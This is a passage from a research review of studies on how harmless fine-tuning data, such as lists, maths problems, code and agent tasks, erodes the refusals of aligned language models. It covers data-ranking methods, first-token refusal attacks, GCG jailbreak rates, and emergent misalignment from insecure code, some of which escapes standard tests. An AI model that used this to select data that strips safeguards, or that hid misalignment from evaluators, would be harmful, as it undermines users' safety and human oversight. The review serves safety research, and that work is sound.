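| Gradient ranking | Top 100, Alpaca | Bottom 100, Alpaca | Top 100, Dolly | Bottom 100, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful anchors only | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) |
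| Harmful and safe anchors | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) |

With harmful anchors alone, the ranking fails on both datasets. On Alpaca, the top and bottom sets are both far more damaging than a random sample, but their results are too close, given their spreads, to tell which is worse. Examples at the two extremes seem to share something that the similarity does not capture. On Dolly, the order is reversed. The 100 examples whose gradients most resemble those of harmful examples eroded safety no more than random examples did, while the 100 that resemble them least raised the ASR to nearly 50%.

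Adding the safe anchors puts the top and bottom selections in the right order on both datasets. The separation is clear on Alpaca, with 66.5% for the top selection and 3.8% for the bottom. It is less clear on Dolly, where the 100 examples ranked safest gave 17.5%, above the random average of 8.2%, though the spreads overlap. The two-sided score therefore finds damaging examples in Dolly but does not reliably find mild ones.

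Representation matching failed on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. Training on the 100 examples closest to the harmful anchors gave a judge ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 furthest away and 41.0% for a random 100. Screening the dataset with this method would therefore have removed some of its least harmful examples. Two-sided gradient matching ranked the same dataset correctly, with an ASR of 53.4% for the top-ranked examples and 19.4% for the bottom-ranked ones.

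He and colleagues conclude from this contrast that gradients are more reliable than hidden states, because hidden states do not track training updates. This is plausible, and the way gradients combine inputs and errors supports it. But the two methods also differed in their anchors, since only the gradient method used safe ones. Without safe anchors, gradient matching failed as badly on Dolly as representation matching did on GSM8K.

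Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, tested the missing combination of hidden states and safe anchors. To choose a layer, they strengthened and weakened each layer's weights by 10 or 20% and counted how often the model refused 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as one about killing time. The layer with the greatest effect on refusals was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen2.5, well before the final layer, which He and colleagues had used. On both Alpaca and Dolly, scoring examples at that layer against safe and harmful anchors separated damaging from mild examples better than using harmful anchors alone. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 49.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 0.25% for the 1,000 lowest-ranked, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Hidden states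 can therefore rank these examples well, and their apparent weakness in earlier work was probably due in part to the lack of safe anchors. Li and colleagues did not repeat the GSM8K test that had gone wrong.

### How much depends on the anchors

Ten harmful examples are a small basis for ranking tens of thousands of harmless ones. When He and colleagues replaced the illegal-activities anchors with ten examples of hate speech, the ASR for the top 100 was 40.2% (12.2) instead of 66.5%, and for the bottom 100 it was 11.1% (7.7) instead of 3.8%. The top 100 still had the higher ASR, but the gap shrank by more than half. Halving the number of harmful anchors weakened the method more. In the side experiments, the top set's ASR was only 17.1% with five anchors, compared with 54.8% with ten.

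The illegal-activities anchors all come from one category, although AdvBench covers many. The team suspects that this helped, because averaging over a mixed set of harms would blur the reference gradient. That may be right, but they compared only two categories. Illegal-activities requests may instead resemble AdvBench more than hate speech does. If the team chose its anchors and the ten-token limit after seeing comparisons like these on the same test, the main results will be somewhat inflated, and replications by other groups are better evidence than the spread over five runs.

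### Training other models on the same examples

The scores come from the gradients and hidden states of Llama-2-7b-Chat, so the selected examples might have been damaging only to that model. He and colleagues trained three other models on the same Alpaca selections without computing new scores. The table again shows the ASR according to the GPT-3.5 judge.

| 100 Alpaca examples | Llama-2-13b-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Chat | Gemma-7B-Instruct |
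|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.8% (8.5) | 25.9% (3.4) | 34.2% (8.0) |
| By representation matching | 71.8% (3.6) | 57.0% (9.5) | 49.3% (5.1) |
| By gradient matching | 61.8% (4.0) | 43.3% (11.3) | 48.8% (7.5) |

The selected sets damaged safety more than random ones in every model, but the gap shrank as models became less similar to the one used for selection. For representation matching, the gap was 58 points in the original model, 43 in its larger sibling, 31 in the next Llama generation and 15 in Google's Gemma. Gemma was also fine-tuned at a lower learning rate, which may explain part of its smaller gap. The danger plausibly comes partly from features of the examples themselves, such as their format, which would affect most models, and partly from how a particular model learned to refuse.

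The 100 Dolly examples selected by representation matching gave only 31.8% on the smaller model but 63.1% (7.1) on the 13-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, gradient matching gave a similar 64.3% (6.7), and random examples gave 19.7% (13.4). The low figure evidently reflects how the smaller model responded to the examples more than the quality of the selection. A ranking validated on a single model may therefore miss examples that are dangerous to closely related models.

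### What "close to harmful data" means

The gradient results suggest that harmless examples erode safety most when a training step on them favours the opening of a compliant answer over the opening of a refusal, as measured in the aligned model before fine-tuning begins. Summarising this research as "harmless data erodes safety most when it is close to harmful data" can mislead, because the two need not share a subject. One of the highest-ranked Alpaca examples, for instance, asks for an animal that can fly. Similarity to harmful examples is also not enough on its own, as the reversed rankings show.

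There is strong evidence that such examples are unusually damaging for Llama-2-7b-Chat. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-sided selection with a different test set, HEx-PHI, a stricter baseline, and GPT-4 as the judge, and again found the selected examples nearly as damaging as harmful data. The harmfulness score rose from 1.18 before fine-tuning to 3.52 after 100 selected Alpaca examples and 3.40 after 100 from Dolly. Random examples left it at 1.13 and 1.21, and openly harmful ones raised it to 3.55.

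The top of the ranking is less dependable for other models. Li and colleagues recomputed the two-sided gradient score on three newer models, then used LoRA to train each on the 1,000 highest-ranked and the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. These are their results on DirectHarm4, again judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
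| Llama 3, Alpaca | 11.25% | 25.00% | 49.00% | 4.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 11.25% | 55.25% | 74.50% | 37.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 13.25% | 22.50% | 11.00% | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 13.25% | 54.00% | 67.25% | 37.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.25% | 27.50% | 44.50% | 7.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.25% | 50.50% | 60.50% | 20.25% |

In Llama 3.1, the Alpaca examples ranked most damaging did less harm than random ones, and the same happened on the study's other two test sets, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. The lowest-ranked examples did less harm than random ones in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test. The ranking seems better at finding mild examples than dangerous ones, which is the opposite of the original study's result on Dolly. However, the lowest-ranked Alpaca sets left models safer than before fine-tuning, possibly because some refusals remained in the data. A score that measures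 distance from safe answers would have ranked those refusals lowest, and they would have acted as safety training.

Even where the ranking works, it doesn't show that closeness causes the damage. He et al. measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of harmless data and those of their harmful anchors. It was slightly positive for lists (0.05) and GSM8K (0.01), and slightly negative for random selections (−0.04 on average). Taken literally, the Taylor argument implies that a step on random examples should make harmful answers slightly less probable. Yet fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 0% to 13%. Similarity to harmful gradients alone cannot explain this increase, but the missing term for refusals or the many steps after the first may.

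Other scores find equally damaging examples without using harmful data. Guan and colleagues ranked examples by the size of each example's gradient, corrected for answer length, and reached harmfulness scores of 3.47 on Alpaca and 3.71 on Dolly. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), groups of examples with similar hidden states did about 16% more damage than the 100 examples closest to harmful anchors. Closeness to harmful data could therefore be a symptom of some other property, such as a very uniform style of answer.

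Selecting 100 examples for training is also a different task from removing dangerous ones from a large collection. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the two-sided score to remove a fifth of a training mixture of about 940,000 examples. The ASR of a small Qwen model under an automated jailbreak, measured with a classifier, barely changed, falling from 47.7% to 46.3%. Their own filter, which compared gradients over whole answers with harmful anchors alone, reduced it to 37.0%.

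## Maths problems, lists and tasks with fixed answers

The examples that He and colleagues ranked as most damaging resembled each other more in form than in topic. The top Alpaca examples by representation matching were all lists. Gradient matching selected a more mixed set, which depended on the anchors. With illegal-activities anchors, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and with hate-speech anchors, 32 were sums or unit conversions. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began as a list. The team suspected that the form of these answers causes the damage, and tested this on examples chosen without the ranking.

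### Lists and sums from Alpaca

The researchers searched Alpaca's instructions for phrases that typically ask for a list or a calculation, and drew 100 random examples of each kind. They also rewrote the answers in random Alpaca examples as lists. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on each set with the same recipe as before. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench according to the GPT-3.5 judge, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

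| 100 Alpaca examples | Judge ASR | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) | 1.6 |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% (7.0) | 2.7 |
| Random, with answers in list form | 55.5% (5.4) | 3.4 |
| Maths | 56.3% (10.0) | 3.5 |

The reformatted set is the cleanest evidence that format matters, because the ASR rose more than fourfold even though the requests and topics stayed the same. But reformatting both turns the answers into lists and makes them all begin alike. The uniform opening may well be the more important change, since ordinary requests for lists did less damage. Alpaca does not always answer such requests with a numbered list. For example, its answer to a request for three planets is "Mercury, Venus, and Earth".

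The maths result is harder to interpret because Alpaca's maths examples differ from the random ones in length as well as subject, as many of their answers are a bare number. Format also does not fully explain the ranking results. The 100 lists that representation matching selected gave an ASR of 71.0%, compared with 39.4% for lists drawn at random.

### One hundred school maths problems

GSM8K also consists of maths problems, but its answers are short worked solutions in words. After training on 100 random GSM8K problems, the model had an average judge ASR of 41.0%, about three times the figure for random Alpaca examples. The standard deviation was 17.5 points, so a single run could easily have given 25% or 60%. Still, the 28-point gap between the GSM8K and Alpaca averages is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

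He et al. also tested each model's maths ability on 500 GSM8K test questions. They selected the top and bottom sets using the two-sided gradient score.

| Fine-tuning data | Judge ASR | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.4% |
| Top 100 GSM8K problems | 53.4% (4.0) | 21.0% (2.0) |
| Random 100 | 41.0% (17.5) | 21.0% (1.4) |
| Bottom 100 | 19.4% (16.0) | 19.2% (1.7) |

All three sets consist of school maths problems with worked solutions, so neither subject nor broad format explains the 34-point gap between the top and bottom sets. The cause must be a finer difference, perhaps in the wording of the first sentence.

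Since accuracy was nearly equal, He and colleagues suggest that one could select data that is just as useful and much less harmful. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because the largest gain was 2.6 points, or 13 of 500 questions. Training on 100 problems therefore taught the model very little maths, whichever problems were used. It is still unclear whether low-ranked problems would teach as much as the others in a dataset large enough to improve the model.

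The team offered two conjectures about why lists and maths are damaging. One is based on the small gradient similarities to harmful data mentioned earlier (0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random Alpaca examples). The random figure varied by only 0.003 between samples, so the differences are probably real, but they are a weak basis for an explanation. A cosine of 0.05 means only 0.25% (0.05²) of the gradient's squared length lies along the harmful direction. Lists were also five times as similar to harmful data as GSM8K was, yet random samples of lists and GSM8K eroded safety about equally (39.4% and 41.0%).

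### Refusal in the opening words

The other conjecture, which has much better evidence, is that such data changes how the model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

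The researchers tested the effect of such an opening by itself on the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, according to a GPT-4 judge. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal follows such an apology. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making these openings likely, and there is little need for it to change the rest of the answer.

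When the team gave the aligned model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, not far below that of the base model. Safety training had made harmful openings very unlikely but had hardly changed what follows them, so anything that later makes such openings more likely also makes full harmful answers more likely.

Benign fine-tuning can disturb the opening of a response because aligned models have usual openings for harmless requests too. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while most fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer, so the training target begins with a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. Suppose the model gives "1." a probability of 0.001 as an opening and gives each later token of the answer a probability of 0.8. The loss is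 −ln 0.001, or 6.9, on the opening and 0.22 on each later token. The gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score (before conversion to a probability) is *p* − 1. This is −0.999 for the opening and −0.2 for each later token, so the gradient is about five times as large for the opening.

These probabilities are invented, but Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the same pattern in two benign datasets, where gradients were much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. They suggest that these large updates also affect responses to harmful requests, disrupting the first few tokens of refusals. If every training answer begins with "1." or starts with a calculation, the updates also push in a consistent direction. Updates from answers with varied openings should partly cancel out, which would explain why reformatting random Alpaca answers did so much damage.

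### Summaries, database queries and maths

The two datasets were SAMSum, in which the model summarises chat conversations, and SQL Create Context, in which it turns questions into database queries. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on each of them and on GSM8K, making three passes over the data in batches of 64. The table shows the results without any defence. The ASR is the share of answers to HEx-PHI that the GPT-4 judge rated 5, averaged over three runs.

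| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% (0.2) | 1.8% (0.3) |
| SAMSum | 23.4% (2.5) | 2.0% (0.2) |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% (1.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |
| GSM8K | 3.3% (0.4) | 2.9% (0.2) |

In Llama 2, nearly nine tenths of the erosion happened in the first ten updates, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest. By then, the ASR had reached 22.1% in the SAMSum run and 13.6% in the SQL Create Context run. More than 600 updates later, it was only 25.5% and 14.9%. This timing fits the first-tokens account well and is hard to reconcile with slow forgetting over a long training run.

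Gemma, by contrast, lost almost no safety on any of the datasets. Its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, which probably helped, although openly harmful examples still raised its ASR to 81.6% at that rate. The way Gemma answered before fine-tuning may also have mattered. Its outputs on SQL Create Context scored 88.0% for word overlap with the correct queries at that stage, compared with 14.9% for Llama 2. Gemma was apparently already writing bare queries, so training didn't need to change its openings much. This explanation fits SAMSum less well, because Gemma had more to learn there (its score rose from 36.0% to 51.5%) and its ASR still barely moved.

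GSM8K is harder to explain this way. Its solutions also begin without a pleasantry, so they should have disturbed Llama's openings as well, yet the ASR rose by less than two points. The model did learn from the data, as its maths accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7%. Length may be part of the explanation. When training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, the opening of a long worked solution contributes less than the opening of a one-line query. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, show that the same examples can erode safety more or less depending on how their tokens are weighted. They divided the tokens of each answer into groups by role and varied each group's share of the loss. Safety erosion changed steadily with these shares, at matched task accuracy.

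### Does protecting the opening prevent the damage?

If changes to the first tokens cause the erosion, preventing those changes should stop it. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a training objective that penalises departures from the aligned model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. This objective reduced Llama's ASR from 23.4% to 3.2% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, and from 15.4% to 3.2% after fine-tuning on SQL Create Context, with almost no loss of task performance.

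A control experiment weakens this apparent confirmation for benign data. When the researchers applied the weak penalty equally to every token, the ASR was 3.9% after SAMSum and 3.3% after SQL Create Context, practically as low as with extra protection for the opening tokens. That extra protection was needed only against deliberate attacks. With 100 openly harmful examples, the weak penalty left the ASR at 86.2%, while the version that protected the opening reduced it to 4.6%. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, when most of the benign erosion occurs. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the penalty and some to the gradual increase in learning rate.

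Another experiment supports the account more directly. The researchers trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after it had begun a harmful answer, so that its safety no longer depended on the opening alone. This training cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given five tokens of a harmful answer. The modified model also lost less safety than the original when the researchers fine-tuned both on benign datasets. However, the extra training included 256 additional harmful requests paired with refusals, so it may have strengthened refusals in general as well as extending them deeper into the answer.

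How far into an answer safety training takes effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a staged training method suppressed tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation did, on average over three models. The standard method still had some effect there, so "a few tokens deep" describes a tendency that varies with the training method. Fine-tuning on lists and bare calculations might weaken safety less in a model with deeper safety training, and results from Llama 2 would then overstate the risk for that model.

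### Multiple-choice and other fixed-answer tasks

Many companies fine-tune models for tasks with one correct answer per question. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested seven such datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat: GSM8K, the true-or-false questions of BoolQ, the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and four sets in which the model picks the right ending or missing word (HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande). They trained on each full dataset for one pass, using LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32. They used a HarmBench classifier to judge the answers to two sets of harmful requests.

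On AdvBench, the ASR was 0% before fine-tuning and stayed there after fine-tuning on each of the seven datasets. On a second set of harmful questions, it fell from 19% to between 14% and 18%. Fine-tuning other models on PIQA gave nearly the same result, with an AdvBench ASR of 0% for Llama 3 and 0.19% (one request in 520) for GPT-3.5. More passes over PIQA did not noticeably change the result for Llama 2.

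The fine-tuned Llama 2 models still gave harmful answers to 14% or more of the questions in the second test, so they probably had not just learned to answer everything with a letter, which a judge would rate as harmless. After fine-tuning on PIQA, however, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on that test dropped from 17% to 0%, and it may have carried over the answer format.

How much a model learns does not seem to determine the damage either. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag raised Llama 2's accuracy on that task from 26.9% to 93.6%, the largest change in the study, without any measurable erosion of safety. Eiras and colleagues think the structure of the data makes the difference. A model learns from instruction datasets to do whatever a request asks, while it learns from fixed-answer datasets to solve one recognisable kind of problem. The first-tokens account suggests that the opening of an answer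 also matters, because an answer that starts with "1." can continue as a set of harmful instructions, while starting with the letter of an option leaves almost no room for harmful instructions to follow.

The study compares its zeros with ASRs of 16.1% for Alpaca and 12.1% for Dolly from the 2023 experiments, and wrongly describes the conditions as the same. The 2023 experiments trained all the weights, tested the models on HEx-PHI and used GPT-4 as the judge. On AdvBench, scored by keyword matching, the 2023 team found an ASR of only 5.2% for Alpaca. Fixed-answer data still seems to erode safety less than instruction data, but by a smaller margin than the comparison implies. The zeros also apply only to the datasets' usual format. Eiras and colleagues made most of the same datasets damaging by deliberately changing how the questions and answers were presented, which is further evidence that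 subject matter is not the main cause.

### When maths data is mild

GSM8K has now appeared with an ASR of 0%, 3.3% and 41.0% on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares the training runs.

| Study | GSM8K problems | Passes and batch size | Learning rate | Test | Judge ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 100 random | 5, batches of 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | AdvBench | 41.0% |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Full training set | 3, batches of 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | HEx-PHI | 3.3% |
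| Eiras and colleagues | Full training set | 1, batches of 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | AdvBench | 0% |

The damaging run used by far the least data and made 25 updates, compared with roughly 350 and 230 in the two mild runs, so erosion does not simply increase with the amount of maths training. That run also had a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and the studies used different judges and prompt templates. In a separate check by He and colleagues, a model trained on the top-ranked GSM8K problems was much less harmful with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same number of passes, so this check does not isolate the effect of batch size.

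AdvBench can also give a low figure when a harder test would show erosion, as it did for the Llama 2 model that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on school maths. The 0% that Eiras and colleagues found for GSM8K may therefore hide some loss of safety on other requests.

Results for newer models are less reassuring. *RefusalGuard* reports the following ASRs for two of them after fine-tuning on GSM8K with LoRA and no defence. The ASRs count every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. JailbreakBench is another collection of harmful requests.

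| Model | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36% | 34% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 42% | 39% | 46% |

In the study's record of a standard fine-tuning run, the Llama model's ASR was 7% before training, so most of its ASR after GSM8K is probably due to erosion. Using LoRA is evidently not enough to keep the erosion from maths data small. Maths was not unusual among the datasets in this study. Training the same Llama model on medical questions gave ASRs of 33% to 38%, and training it on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, gave 34.5% to 39.5%. The recipe or the model seems to have mattered more than the data, since three very different datasets gave ASRs within two points of one another on every test.

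These figures need confirmation, because the study doesn't report how much they vary between runs and its measures seem inconsistent with each other. For Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on GSM8K, 36% of answers to AdvBench were not refusals, but a column that appears to give the share with the worst harmfulness rating lists 42%. Some answers must therefore have been counted as both refusals and fully harmful.

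Current evidence suggests that fine-tuning on GSM8K does little damage to the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT when training covers the full dataset with batches of 32 or more and a learning rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. It damages the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat when training consists of a few dozen updates on 100 problems, with small batches and a higher learning rate. It also appears to damage the safety of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 under LoRA. None of these studies varied the model, the amount of data and the learning rate one at a time, so it is not yet clear which of them explains the difference.

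## Code, technical data and a full post-training mixture

Training on ordinary programming data may make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, as training on lists and maths problems can. Most of the research on code and safety, however, concerns code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code can make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, but these results do not show how ordinary code affects refusals.

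### Ordinary code

Few published studies appear to measure refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary code. In one, Llama 2's ASR rose after training on database queries. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports a higher ASR in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on a code dataset. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), Llama 2 models fine-tuned on harmless data had an unsafety score of 22.16% when training changed all the weights and 33.57% when it changed only a small set of parameters. Those figures are averages over code, maths and versions of Alpaca in several languages, so they do not isolate the effect of code.

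The most detailed results come from Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained five models on CodeActInstruct, a collection of harmless tasks that a model solves by writing code, then tested them on harmful tasks from one benchmark, RedCode-Exec, and harmless tasks from another, MINT-ALFWorld. The table shows each rate before and after fine-tuning.

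| Model | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% | 22.6% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% | 70.2% → 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% | 41.1% → 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% | 50.8% → 83.9% |

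Refusals fell in all five models, so ordinary code data can erode safety. But the study's ASR, in the first column of figures, counts only harmful tasks that the model completed. A failed attempt counts as neither a success nor a refusal, so the ASR can rise simply because the agent has become more skilled. Qwen's ASR rose by 28 points while its refusals fell by only 3, so most of that rise must have another cause. In GPT-4o mini, the loss of refusals explains at most about a quarter of the rise. Most of the models also refused few of these tasks to begin with, which left little room for refusals to fall.

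The same study found an even clearer case with web navigation data. After training on it, Qwen carried out 57.1% of harmful web tasks instead of 14.3%, although its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. Its success on harmless web tasks also more than doubled, from 3.0% to 7.3%. Counting only completed harmful tasks would therefore give the false impression that the model had lost its refusals.

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether the opening words matter for agents as they do for chat models, by making the fine-tuned Llama agents begin every answer with "I can't". The web agent then refused every harmful task, but the code agent's refusal rate rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%. The code agent still carried out 48.1% of harmful tasks, compared with 63.4% without the added words. After training on code, the model could evidently begin with a refusal and still do the task. Restoring the usual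 opening may therefore protect a code-writing agent much less than it protects a chat model.

None of this shows how often a model fine-tuned on ordinary code answers harmful requests in conversation. An experiment could measure this by fine-tuning an aligned model on a standard set of programming exercises and testing it on HEx-PHI or DirectHarm4, with the same model fine-tuned on Alpaca as a comparison.

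### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to Reddy and colleagues, the effect was absent in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

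The two controls suggest that the cause is the assistant putting a user at risk without being asked to and without warning them. Training on secure code shows that programming data as such is not responsible. In the teaching control, the answers still contain insecure code, but the user asked for it, which suggests that the flaws alone are not responsible either.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with their own secure and insecure answers to the original requests, and again only the insecure ones caused misalignment. When they trained models on advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, only incorrect advice caused misalignment. Bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, but they attribute this to how they generated the advice and to the code-trained model's tendency to answer questions with code, which their grader did not count as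 misaligned.

Tests of emergent misalignment measure whether a model gives harmful answers to ordinary requests, while tests of lost refusals measure whether it complies with harmful ones. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly, most of which a well-behaved model should answer. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The request was harmless, so the harm came from the answer and not from a failure to refuse. A model could score badly on these prompts and still refuse most of AdvBench, or the reverse.

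The team also tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the loss of safety training. They took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it on the same incorrect data. Its misalignment score was 7% at the start, confined to a few narrow areas, but after training it was about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. A model can therefore become misaligned without losing any refusal training. With reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards incorrect answers, the unaligned model was affected more than the aligned one, so safety training may offer some protection in that setting.

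To find a mechanism, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke this activity down into 2.1 million separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad data makes the model act like a kind of character it learned in earlier training. Lists and maths problems don't evoke such a character, and the explanations for their effect concern how an answer begins.

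Further training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but training on 100 harmless examples can remove most of an aligned model's refusals. A developer who used harmless data to repair a misaligned model would therefore need to test its refusals separately.

A low misalignment score is not conclusive either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that told them to be malicious, a technique that reduces misalignment on standard tests. These models still showed substantial misalignment under other system prompts, including harmless ones. The original model and one trained on secure code did not, which is further evidence that ordinary code does not cause this problem.

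The division is less clear for agents. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use and then testing it in scenarios where it could leak information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of trials, compared with 15.5% after training on records generated to be harmless from the start and about 24% after training on adversarial records. Data with no deliberate flaws can therefore also change a model's behavior where no refusal is involved, though the effect appeared only in certain settings.

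### Engineering, legal and cybersecurity data

Companies also fine-tune models on specialist text that contains little or no code. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) compared Alpaca with three such datasets: 1,131 questions on electrical engineering, 500 on law and 476 on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity examples are defensive, and a typical one describes a piece of Android malware and recommends software to block it. The comparison also included two openly harmful datasets, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, with about 5,000 examples each.

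The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset using LoRA and stopped when the training loss fell to 1.3, so that every model fitted its data about equally well. They then ran three automated jailbreaks, the best known of which is GCG. These jailbreaks search for text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The researchers also gave the models harmful requests from HarmBench without a jailbreak. A HarmBench classifier judged the answers.

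| Fine-tuning data | ASR with GCG | Average ASR, three jailbreaks | ASR, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Alpaca | 16.3% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 21.7% | 17.75% |
| LAT-Harmful | 35.0% | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| CB-Harmful | 56.3% | 61.7% | 62.25% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that specialist data makes models more vulnerable, but the effects are so small that they could easily be due to chance. The published breakdown by type of request implies that each jailbreak test used 80 requests, so the largest increase, 5 percentage points with GCG, amounts to four requests. In the legal model, three more successes came from the copyright category, which consists mainly of requests for song lyrics and passages from books. On 400 plain requests, the cybersecurity model gave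 three more harmful answers than the original.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the ASR on plain requests by only half a percentage point in this experiment, yet Guo and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.4% after training all the weights of the same model on 100 Alpaca examples. Training in this experiment was probably too light to reveal much difference between harmless datasets, so the table does not prove that technical data is safe.

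The study also looked for features of the data that predict average ASR. It used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Six features had statistically significant correlations.

| Feature | Correlation with ASR |
|---|---|
| Length of answers | 0.714 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.708 |
| Toxicity of answers | 0.701 |
| Variety of words in prompts | 0.613 |
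| Positive sentiment of prompts | −0.664 |
| Variety of words in answers | −0.714 |

These correlations mostly reflect differences between the harmful datasets and the others. Answers in the two harmful sets average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 in the Alpaca, engineering and legal data, and the harmful sets' prompts score at least 18 times as high for toxicity. Longer answers also repeat more words, so the last feature in the table is partly another measure of length. Among the Alpaca, engineering and legal sets, two of the relationships are reversed. The legal data has the shortest answers, the most varied vocabulary and the highest ASR, while the engineering data has the longest answers and the lowest ASR.

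The significance levels are also overstated. They match a sample of 18, presumably six datasets with three jailbreaks each, but three tests of one dataset are not three independent observations of its features. With six observations, a correlation of 0.714 has a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In a causal analysis, Pandey and colleagues propose that features such as toxic prompts raise the ASR by making the model's hidden states drift further during training, and estimate that this drift accounts for 93% of the effect of prompt toxicity. But they did not vary toxicity while holding the rest of the data fixed, so the analysis cannot separate its effect from that of the harmful datasets' other harmful features. The study is better evidence that light training on specialist data does little damage than that any of these features makes harmless data erode safety.

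### Comparing gradients across nearly a million examples

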